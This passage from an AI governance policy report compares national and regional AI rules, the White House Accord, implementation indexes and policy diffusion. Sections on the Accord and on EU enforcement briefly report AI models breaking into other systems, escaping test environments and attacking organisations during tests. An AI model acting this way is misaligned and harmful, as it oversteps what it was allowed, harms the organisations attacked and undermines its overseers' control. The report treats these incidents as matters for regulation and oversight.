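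Fines are a small part of enforcement. The rules on recommendation algorithms set them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The generative AI rules refer to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, and let regulators suspend a service. Providers therefore have a strong reason, which Korean companies did not have in 2026, to satisfy the regulator before they launch.

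China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This is another promise, and the agency does not pass laws.

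China partly met its 2025 target through ministry rules, without a comprehensive statute. Ministries can issue such rules without a vote in the National People's Congress. Officials can rewrite them just as quickly, and companies have few ways to challenge the changes.

### The United States

The US federal government has changed its main AI policy instrument several times since 2023. In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but it also required developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to report to the Commerce Department on their training and safety test results. A president cannot create such a duty without existing legal authority, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information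 from industry.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required regular reports. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty to report had existed for less than fifteen months.

The current federal strategy is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its main safety provision recommends that the government "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" in partnership with developers. The plan assigns this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, but does not require companies to submit their models.

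The administration later developed this recommendation without making it compulsory. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. Biden's order had required developers to report, whereas Trump's leaves the choice to them, so PPC Land, a trade news site, overstated the return to safety reviews when it called it "a full circle". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the new order an important step. Chris Lehane of OpenAI added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions".

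Some other promises in the Action Plan gained legal force much faster. The plan called for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The day the plan was published, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to put this requirement into their contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The order affects only companies that sell to the federal government.

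The plan also opposed sending federal AI money to states with "burdensome AI regulations". In December 2025 Trump turned this into another order, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. The administration acted quickly on its promises about ideological neutrality and limits on state regulation, but left safety testing voluntary.

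The order did not cancel any state law, since a president has no power to do that. California's frontier AI statute passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It imposes duties on developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Unlike many commitments, the statute also has a review date, because a state department must recommend every year whether to update its definitions.

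New York's governor signed a similar law in the same month as Trump's order against state laws. The state began registering developers in November 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

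Both states let companies decide much of what they are required to do. A developer can choose a weak framework as long as it covers the required topics. But once a large developer in California has published its framework, it is legally required to follow it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text. It asks each company to set up four layers of control:

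- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The company must also make sure that its models do not break into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had done so or had got out of their test environments.

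The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

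The accord at first had no deadlines. In December 2026 the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time and still go years without completing an audit.

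The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors beyond independence, and no standard to audit against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Financial auditors work to common standards and can lose their licences. If each AI company chooses both its auditor and the test, a clean report from one may mean much less than one from another.

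The accord's dates make it easier to check than most of the strategies, because journalists can ask in January whether all six companies have an auditor. But the accord sets no consequence for a company that does not. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a deception case under existing consumer or securities law, but one that openly abandoned the commitment would probably face only bad publicity and White House disapproval. Other large developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

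### What a new government can undo

The choice of instrument also affects how long a commitment lasts after an election.

| Instrument | Example | What a new government must do to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | White House Accord | Nothing formal. It can stop asking, and companies can stop complying. |
| Strategy | Canada's *AI for All* | Publish another, or cut the funding |
| Executive order | Biden's order of 2023 | Sign a revocation |
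| Decree or ministry rule | South Korea's computing threshold, China's rules on generative AI | Issue a new decree or rule |
| State statute | California's and New York's safety laws | In the state, win a vote to repeal it. In Washington, pass a federal law that overrides it or win in court. |
| National statute | South Korea's AI Framework Act | Win a vote in parliament |

The United States offers a fairly direct comparison between an order and a statute. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill because of other provisions, but Congress overrode the veto and the act became law in January 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) still contained it at the end of Biden's term, and the House Science Committee (2026) cited it in preparing a hearing on Trump's Action Plan. The act has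 therefore survived two changes of president, while Biden's order did not survive one. This comparison somewhat overstates how durable statutes are, because the act mostly coordinates research by federal agencies and few people have a reason to want it repealed. A statute that imposed costly tests on powerful companies would attract more opposition.

How well a statute protects a commitment also depends on the country. Repealing a US federal law usually requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president. In Canada, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a repeal within months. The comparison applies less well to China, where elections do not replace the ruling party, but a change in the leadership's priorities can also undo a commitment.

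A government can also stop a statute from working while leaving it in place. South Korea's ministry suspended investigations and fines without a vote. Several of the act's most important details, including the computing threshold, are in a presidential decree. If the government raised that threshold tenfold, the wording of the act's safety duty would not change, but the duty might apply to no one.

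The obstacles that make a statute hard to repeal also make it hard to pass. This helps explain why US presidents of both parties have used executive orders and voluntary commitments for frontier AI, and why the enforceable duties came from two state legislatures.

Some effects of an executive order can outlast it. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the executive order. The Trump administration revoked the order but chose to keep the institute. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it responsible for the model evaluations in the Action Plan.

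## How much of what governments promise is carried out

Five governments are too few to show how often promises on AI lead to action. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, covers 135 countries in its Global Index on Responsible AI. For the second edition, published in July 2026, researchers looked for each country's AI "frameworks" (laws, strategies, policies and guidelines) and then for evidence that anyone was acting on them. They found such evidence in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures come from the center's announcement of the results, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

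A case is one country's coverage of one subject, such as children's rights. The 55% is a share of these cases, not of individual promises, and a single framework can contain dozens of promises. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as evidence.

### How the index measures implementation

The organisers turned international texts, such as the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, into indicators that each deal with one subject. They hired one local expert per country to look for evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The experts' answers came to more than 68,000 data points. For each subject, the index separates three things:

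1. whether the country has a framework that covers the subject
2. whether that framework is legally binding
3. whether there is evidence of action, which can be an institution, an oversight mechanism, a programme, a technical standard, a monitoring system, a budget or a public consultation

Of the 135 countries, 55 have a framework that covers children's rights in AI, and 27 of those show evidence of implementation. That is an implementation rate of 49%, although only 20% of all the countries have both a framework and evidence. The overall rate of 55% also excludes countries without a framework on a given subject, so a government could raise its rate by promising less.

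Each country also receives a score out of 100. The average is about 35, with 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South, and Norway has the highest score at 74.66. The scores combine AI policy with the work of civil society groups and "enabling conditions", so they are not implementation rates either. According to the Thai news site Post Today (2026), Thailand scored 36.99 overall but only 29.57 for AI policy and 19.55 for civil society. Its enabling conditions must have raised the total, which therefore makes Thailand's policies look better than the experts rated them.

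### More commitments, mostly soft

LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes the index's first edition, which covered 138 countries and the two years to November 2023. Since then, the average number of index subjects covered by a country's frameworks has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The gap between the two therefore grew from 5.7 subjects to 6.4, even though the Global Center on AI Governance reports faster percentage growth in the South (88%, compared with 35% in the North).

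Frameworks on some subjects have spread quickly. The Global Center on AI Governance counted 24 countries with frameworks on gender and AI in the first edition of its index (2024) and 55 in the second. The organisers revised their measurement framework between editions, which may explain part of the rise.

Most of the new commitments are non-binding (164 of 215 recent frameworks). In the Global South, 78% of all cases rely on non-binding texts, compared with 42% in the Global North.

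For four subjects, the published results allow a comparison between frameworks and action:

| Subject | Countries with a framework | Countries with evidence of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 71 | 106, with or without a framework |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 47 | 52, with or without a framework |
| Children's rights | 55 | 27 of the 55 |
| Gender equality | 55 | 24 of the 55 |

At least 35 countries have some activity on AI literacy but no framework on it. Universities or charities may run some of this activity, but the figures for language cover only government-led projects, and more countries have such projects than have frameworks on language. Governments evidently do not need to make a formal commitment before they act. So even when experts record that a country's strategy promises AI courses and that the courses exist, the country might have had them without the strategy.

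Governments have been more willing to demand openness from others than from themselves. In 58% of countries, some framework covers the transparency of AI systems, more than for any other subject in the index. Only 18% require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses, the worst result for any indicator. Without this disclosure, other promises are harder to check. If a government promised to audit every AI system that decides welfare claims, outsiders would need a list of those systems to tell whether it had audited them all.

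### Skills and ethics in Africa

Africa has the lowest average score of any region, at 22. Across 39 African countries, the experts recorded 170 cases in which a framework covered a subject, and 21% of these were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5% of the African indicators have no framework and that fully binding rules cover 4.68%.

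African governments have made the most commitments on ethics and sustainability, but the experts found evidence of implementation for only 20.45% of them. The rate for labour and skills was 65.52%, which is above the global average.

These exact percentages are based on small numbers of cases. They would fit 9 of 44 cases for ethics and 19 of 29 for labour and skills. Even so, a few mistakes would not explain the gap. If those are the counts, the experts would have had to overlook evidence in about 20 of the 44 ethics cases for the two rates to be equal.

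The label "labour and skills" covers both training and the protection of workers. Worldwide, 72 countries have frameworks on retraining, but only 39 have frameworks on labour protection. The Africa AI Governance Index, for which 97 researchers scored all 54 African states on 80 indicators, suggests that training also accounts for most of Africa's good result. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that protections for workers whose jobs AI changes scored near the bottom across the continent, and that none of the national strategies assessed dealt explicitly with the conditions of people who label data for AI companies. African governments therefore seem to be doing more to carry out their promises to teach people about AI than their promises to protect workers.

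### Why training might get further

The Global Index, according to Le360, attributes the differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than to political ambition. The lower rate in the Global South fits this explanation, but frameworks there are also more often non-binding, and the published averages do not show whether capacity or legal status matters more. General capacity also cannot explain why the same governments do so much better on one subject than on another. A shortage of specific skills could explain it if ethics commitments need scarcer ones, which is plausible because a ministry can hire teachers for an AI course more easily than specialists who can test an algorithm for discrimination.

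Cost may also affect which promises governments carry out. A government can start a training programme on a small budget and expand it later, but an oversight body needs permanent staff and legal powers before it can do much. Lawyers Hub found that dedicated budgets and independent oversight authorities are rare across Africa, which suggests that money is short. However, neither index compares the costs of different kinds of commitment.

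Another possible reason is that training gives voters something they can use and ministers something to announce, whereas ethics rules often restrict what the government itself may do. The experts found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and those governments would have reason to avoid strict oversight. The low rate of disclosure fits this explanation, but it could also be because officials lack the staff to compile a register.

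Part of the gap may also come from how the experts look for evidence. A training programme has a website, a launch event and graduates who can be counted, but a regulator that privately persuades a hospital to change its software may leave no public record.

None of these explanations has been properly tested. One test would be to compare binding and non-binding frameworks on the same subject in countries of similar wealth. The Global Center on AI Governance promised in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) to release all the evidence as open data, which should make this comparison possible.

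### What the evidence can miss

Evidence of implementation in the index can range from a single consultation to a fully staffed inspectorate. A committee can have a budget and a website without ever meeting. South Korea's support desk for companies could count as implementation of its AI act in a future edition, even if the ministry were still suspending investigations and fines.

Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) lists the measures that earned praise for Nigeria, the highest-scoring African country. They include a national training scheme and a data protection act that requires a parent's consent before anyone processes a child's data. The act's wording does not show how many companies ask for that consent.

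The experts also had limited time. *Invitation to Collaborate* (Adeleke, 2025) asked research organisations in Europe and North America to join the project. It estimated that collecting and reviewing the data would take 40 to 60 hours, after about 20 hours of training. With roughly 500 data points per country, that allows five to seven minutes per data point. Many were probably quick yes-or-no answers, and reviewers checked the experts' work, but that is too little time to investigate whether an agency enforces a rule. The organisers asked these partners to work unpaid because the project's funding was reserved for poorer and underrepresented regions. Unpaid researchers may search less thoroughly, which would make the Global North look worse than it is. Poor official websites could make the Global South look worse too.

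National audit offices can look deeper because they usually have a legal right to see internal government records. Several European offices examined their own governments' use of AI for EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Such audits take far more work per country, so they are unlikely to cover 135 countries soon.

Measuring how much harm a government has prevented requires an estimate of what would have happened without its measures, which even perfect evidence of implementation would not provide. Counting known harms would not provide it either. Kenya and Ghana both score above the global average, yet both are among the countries where the researchers documented cases of "unacceptable-risk" AI. Their oversight may have failed, or they may simply have journalists and campaigners who are free to report such cases.

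The index covers safety provisions less well than ethics provisions. Its organisers built it around human rights, and they criticise current safety policy for focusing on technical safeguards. Its averages also give every country the same weight, although the risks from frontier models depend much more on the few countries where companies build them than on countries such as Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria, which have all recently adopted measures on AI safety.

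### How other indexes compare

The Africa AI Governance Index supports the main finding of the Global Index. In every part of the continent, states scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. The African index is a partly independent check because a different team compiled it using different indicators, but both teams relied on local researchers and probably read many of the same documents.

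The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives very different results for Asia. It uses 69 indicators to assess how well governments can bring AI into public services, including infrastructure and adoption as well as governance. The table compares the 2025 rankings, as reported in BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025), with scores from the 2026 Global Index.

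| Country | Readiness Index, world rank | Global Index, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 43.58 |
| Singapore | 7 | 45.21 |
| South Korea | 8 | 47.69 |
| Japan | 14 | 55.66 |
| Thailand | 32 | 36.99 |
| Malaysia | 37 | 38.54 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 38.83 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 41.56 |

Both indexes place the first four countries above the other four, but within each group the order in one index is the reverse of the order in the other. Some of this is probably chance, since less than a third of a point separates Malaysia from Indonesia in the Global Index. The rest probably reflects differences in what the indexes measure. China has enormous computing resources and many public AI services, which help it in a ranking of readiness, but it leaves little room for independent civil society groups, which count toward a country's score in the Global Index.

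Neither ranking matches the legal force of countries' rules. Japan scores eight points higher than South Korea in the Global Index, although South Korea's AI act includes fines and Japan's does not. Thailand ranks 32nd or 60th in the world on AI, depending on the ranking, but neither position shows which promises its government has kept.

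## How regional law and international guidance make national policies alike

Officials writing national AI policies read foreign strategies, borrow definitions from international organisations and, in the EU, work under a law that 27 countries share. Political scientists call this diffusion: one government's choices depend on choices other governments made earlier. Indexes, however, score each country as if its government had written its AI policies alone. Gilardi stresses in *Transnational diffusion* (2012), a review of the research, that convergence can result from diffusion but need not. Two governments can also arrive at the same rule separately because they face the same problem.

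### Four ways a policy spreads

**Pressure** occurs when a stronger state or an international organisation makes a policy a condition for something a government wants. Serbia and Moldova, for example, must adopt EU law, which now includes the AI Act, to join the EU, even if they would prefer other rules. If pressure is at work, the policy should follow a demand, and progress should slow when the reward becomes more distant. Gilardi cites an estimate that the prospect of membership explained about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. The EU's conditions became less effective after its 2004 enlargement, mainly because meeting them was politically harder for the remaining candidates.

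Governments also adjust their rules to compete for business. Japan, for example, openly seeks investment by aiming to be the easiest country in which to develop AI. Competition can raise standards too. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers redesigned their cars to keep selling there, and then had a reason to support similar limits elsewhere. A government influenced by competition can be expected to respond more to its rivals than to its neighbours. For example, a country that exports coffee to Europe is more likely to sign an investment treaty if other coffee exporters have signed one.

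National policies can become alike through learning, when officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere. For example, Britain's financial regulator opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016, where companies try out products under its supervision. EU legislators therefore had years of experience to study before they required member states to provide sandboxes for AI. When officials are learning, they adopt a policy after seeing its results and favour the versions that worked. They can still draw the wrong conclusions. Several Latin American governments followed Chile's 1981 pension privatisation partly because savings there had risen, but the rise later turned out to have other causes.

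A government may imitate a policy because respectable countries have it. This probably explains some of the near-universal promises of ethical AI. Imitators act before anyone knows whether the policy works, and they sometimes copy parts that make no sense in their own country. When Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens, its law referred to the Mexican constitution and the list included Venezuela itself.

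Gilardi describes a theory that a norm spreads rapidly once about a third of potential adopters have accepted it. National AI strategies reached that point at the end of 2022, when 68 of 205 states had one. But the pace of adoption hardly changed. An average of 9.5 countries a year adopted their first strategy in 2021 and 2022, and 9 a year did so over the next three years. These totals come from different counts, so the test is rough, but it provides no evidence that countries rushed to conform.

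Similarity between national policies does not by itself show which process made them alike. In Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, J.P. Singh of George Mason University describes a project that used software to group AI strategies by topic. EU countries formed one group and Latin American countries another, with Spain in both. The World Bank's approach resembled that of many developing countries, while the Chinese and US strategies did not fit with any others.

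Singh sees this as evidence that governments learn from one another. It could equally reflect imitation or, in the World Bank's case, pressure from a lender. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which compares public lists of the AI systems that governments use, adds that such documents may look alike because officials face similar administrative problems or have few words for describing AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need dates, drafts and accounts from people who helped write the policies.

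### The OECD's shared wording

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI to benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, robust and safe, with someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations for governments include funding research and preparing workers. Neither the principles nor the recommendations are legally binding.

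The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more legal effect than the principles. The EU's AI Act describes an AI system as one that infers, "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the same phrase appears in the OECD's definition and in the Council of Europe's convention. With a shared definition, different laws apply to roughly the same technology, which saves companies some work, but the laws may still require different things of them.

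The OECD also keeps a public database of government policies, with over 1,000 initiatives from more than 70 jurisdictions, according to Faveri and Bhasin. An official drafting a policy on hospital software can look up what others have tried, although a policy's inclusion is not evidence that it worked.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of loose arrangement against proposals for a central AI regulator. It expects overlapping efforts to act as natural experiments, some of which will fail. That is a fair argument for variety, but governments can learn from the experiments only if someone measures the results. So far, the main indexes mostly record whether activity exists.

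### UNESCO's assessment and Chile

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of 193 member states. Like the OECD's text, the Recommendation is not binding, but it covers more subjects, including culture, gender and the environment. It also states that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring.

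UNESCO offers governments a readiness assessment to help them apply it. The usual steps are:

1. The government agrees to an assessment and forms a national team with UNESCO.
2. A local expert answers a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure.
3. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss the findings.
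4. UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations, and the government decides which of them to follow.

Chile published a national AI policy in 2021 and in 2023 became one of the first countries to complete the assessment. In May 2024 the science ministry issued an updated policy that drew on the findings, and the government sent congress a bill to regulate AI.

The bill sorts AI systems by risk, from unacceptable uses down to uses with no evident risk. That structure comes from the EU's AI Act rather than from UNESCO. UNESCO's assessment may have helped to put ethics and regulation on the government's agenda, but officials turned to the AI Act for the wording of legal duties because it already set out such duties.

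### The African Union's drafting help

The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says the strategy sets benchmarks for control over data, digital infrastructure and the ethical use of AI. Members face no penalty for ignoring the strategy, but by April 2025 technical assistance from the union had enabled 22 of its 55 members to start drafting national strategies in line with it.

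Help with drafting a strategy can have more influence than a published text, since a ministry with few AI specialists may keep much of what its advisers suggest. This would explain why African strategies match the African Union's so closely. But Mauritius and Rwanda published their strategies before the union did, so national strategies may also have influenced the union's. Foreign funders, like those that supported the drafting of Kenya's strategy, could also make strategies more alike.

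### How the EU AI Act binds member states

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not need to pass it into law and cannot weaken it, so a developer in Portugal has the same duties under it as one in Poland.

EU member states must still choose authorities to supervise the market and to approve the bodies that certify products, give these authorities staff and money, and set penalties within the AI Act's limits. The same rule can therefore be enforced much more strictly in a country with a well-staffed regulator. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

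The rules for general-purpose models are more uniform because the Commission's AI Office enforces them itself. Companies have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers. The Commission can now:

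- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The percentage is the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Its powers cover any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. Refusing a request for information is also punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

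The EU AI Office may struggle to use all its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the EU postponed

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or lending, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the same law has also banned AI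 systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

Unlike South Korea's ministry, which postponed its fines by itself, the Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the Act to postpone these duties. When they agreed, companies in all 27 countries gained the extra time at once, because the Act applies directly in each country.

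### The first enforcement cases

Break-outs by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission an early test of its powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

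On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover them because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, which have little in common with an accidental escape.

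Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because its duties cover systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if the exemption covered everything that happens before release. The argument is weaker for a model that a company never put on the market. If the companies win, Europe's main binding safety duty will not apply before release, when some of the most serious known incidents have happened.

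### Do EU rules spread through the market?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. Foreign governments may then copy the rules into their own laws.

The argument that companies spread EU rules to other countries is strongest for safety tests of frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so an evaluation done for the EU also covers customers in Brazil. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. But EU law does not fully explain their safety practices, because most of these companies had published safety frameworks before the EU's duties began, and California and New York also require such frameworks from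 large developers.

Companies can more easily turn labels and user notices on in one country and off in another. They can also withhold a product. Meta refused to sign the code, and the licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred EU-based companies from using the versions that handle images. Meta chose to give up some European users rather than change the product for everyone.

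Evidence that governments model their AI laws on the EU's is also mixed. South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk category, and both laws require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Korean officials seem to have taken this structure from the EU, but they seem to have taken their computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's 2023 order, since the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵. GIGA, a German research institute, describes South Africa's policy framework as "EU-like". But Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed, and Japan chose a law without fines.

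*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that governments would be more likely to use EU law as a blueprint if they shared the EU's concerns, if the EU acted first and if it promoted its rules abroad. The paper distinguishes learning, where governments copy a rule that has proved successful, from imitation, where they copy it before its results are known. The EU's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, so no government that has copied them can have learned from their results. Some may be preparing their companies to sell in Europe, which would fit South Korea. Chile and South Africa probably sell little AI to Europe, so imitation or EU advice seems a more likely explanation for them.

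The United States has meanwhile pushed governments to regulate less. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American companies, and Vice President Vance criticised excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris. That November, in a joint statement on trade, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. The statement did not mention the country's AI act, but a ministry deciding whether to fine an American developer would have to consider that promise.

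The details of the EU's postponement don't fit well with a concession to US pressure, although the EU proposed it in the same month. The delay applies to high-risk systems, which many European companies make and use, and the technical standards for them were late. The powers over general-purpose models started on time, and most of the leading providers of those models in Europe are American. If US pressure had been decisive, those powers would have been the obvious thing to delay. Pressure may still affect how the Commission uses them, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases should give the first real indication.

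### Similar words and equivalent duties

Faveri and Bhasin use the phrase "divergence-within-convergence" to describe governments that agree on broad language but differ on how to carry it out. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* finds this pattern among the largest powers. Texts from the EU, the United States, China and the United Nations all mention safety, transparency and accountability, but their legal force ranges from a binding statute to principles for discussion. The comparison overstates even this similarity, because its main American example is Biden's order, which Trump had revoked more than a year earlier.

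Trade may spread laws more effectively than it changes practice. Gilardi describes research which found that countries tend to strengthen labour rights when their trading partners protect them well, but that the effect is larger on laws than on workplace practice. The same could happen with AI. GIGA notes that many of the AI rules under discussion in Latin America appear to lack precision and means of enforcement.

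The table compares duties by showing what would happen to a large company that sold software for ranking job applicants and never assessed the software's risks. It covers only AI-specific rules, though privacy and discrimination laws may also apply.

| Place | What the AI text provides | Consequence in December 2026 | Consequence in early 2028, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, from December 2027 | None | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
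| South Korea | Providers of high-impact systems must manage risks, since January 2026 | Advice, while the ministry suspends fines | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Companies must cooperate with government measures | Guidance | Guidance |
| Kenya | The strategy promises ethical oversight | None | None |

In December 2026, the company faces no AI-specific fine in any of the four places, although their texts range from a strategy to a detailed statute. By early 2028, it could be fined several hundred times more in the EU than in South Korea, even though the two laws describe its duty in much the same words.

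## Which safety problems a country can solve alone

The gap between European and Korean fines matters more for some AI systems than for others. If South Korea fails to stop a recruitment program from discriminating, most of the people harmed live in South Korea, and its parliament can fix the problem without other countries' agreement. But a country that lets its companies release a model that helps people design pathogens puts people everywhere at risk. Whether countries need a common rule therefore depends on how one country's choice affects the others.

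Economists model such situations as games, in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players choose. In the table, two countries each decide whether to adopt a rule. The invented numbers show the first country's net benefit, and the second country is in the same position.

| Type of problem | Both adopt | Only the first adopts | Only the second adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
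| Rule that pays for itself | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared standard (adopting format A instead of B) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Free-riding | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The economist Scott Barrett (2007) similarly sorts global public goods, which benefit all countries whether or not they contribute, by whose effort they require. Some need only one country's effort, some depend on the country that contributes least, and others depend on all countries' combined effort.

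### Rules that pay for themselves

In the first row, a country loses 2 and gains 5 from the rule, whatever other countries do. Most rules on a government's own use of AI are like this. Canada's directive on automated decision systems protects people who deal with Canadian federal departments, and it would protect them just as well if no other government had such a directive. The same is true of audits of welfare algorithms and public registers of government AI.

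Governments still often fail to adopt such rules, as the low disclosure rate in the Global Index on Responsible AI suggests. The cause is probably domestic, since other countries are not preventing adoption. A payoff table cannot show any conflict between ministries and the people their AI systems affect, because it represents each country as a single decision-maker.

A country may also have enough reason to pay for something that benefits everyone. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. A reliable method for detecting deception in AI models might be similar, since one country could develop and publish it. But according to the review, countries tend to undersupply such goods because each leader would prefer another country to pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the same concern about safety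 research and proposes a jointly funded international project.

### Shared standards

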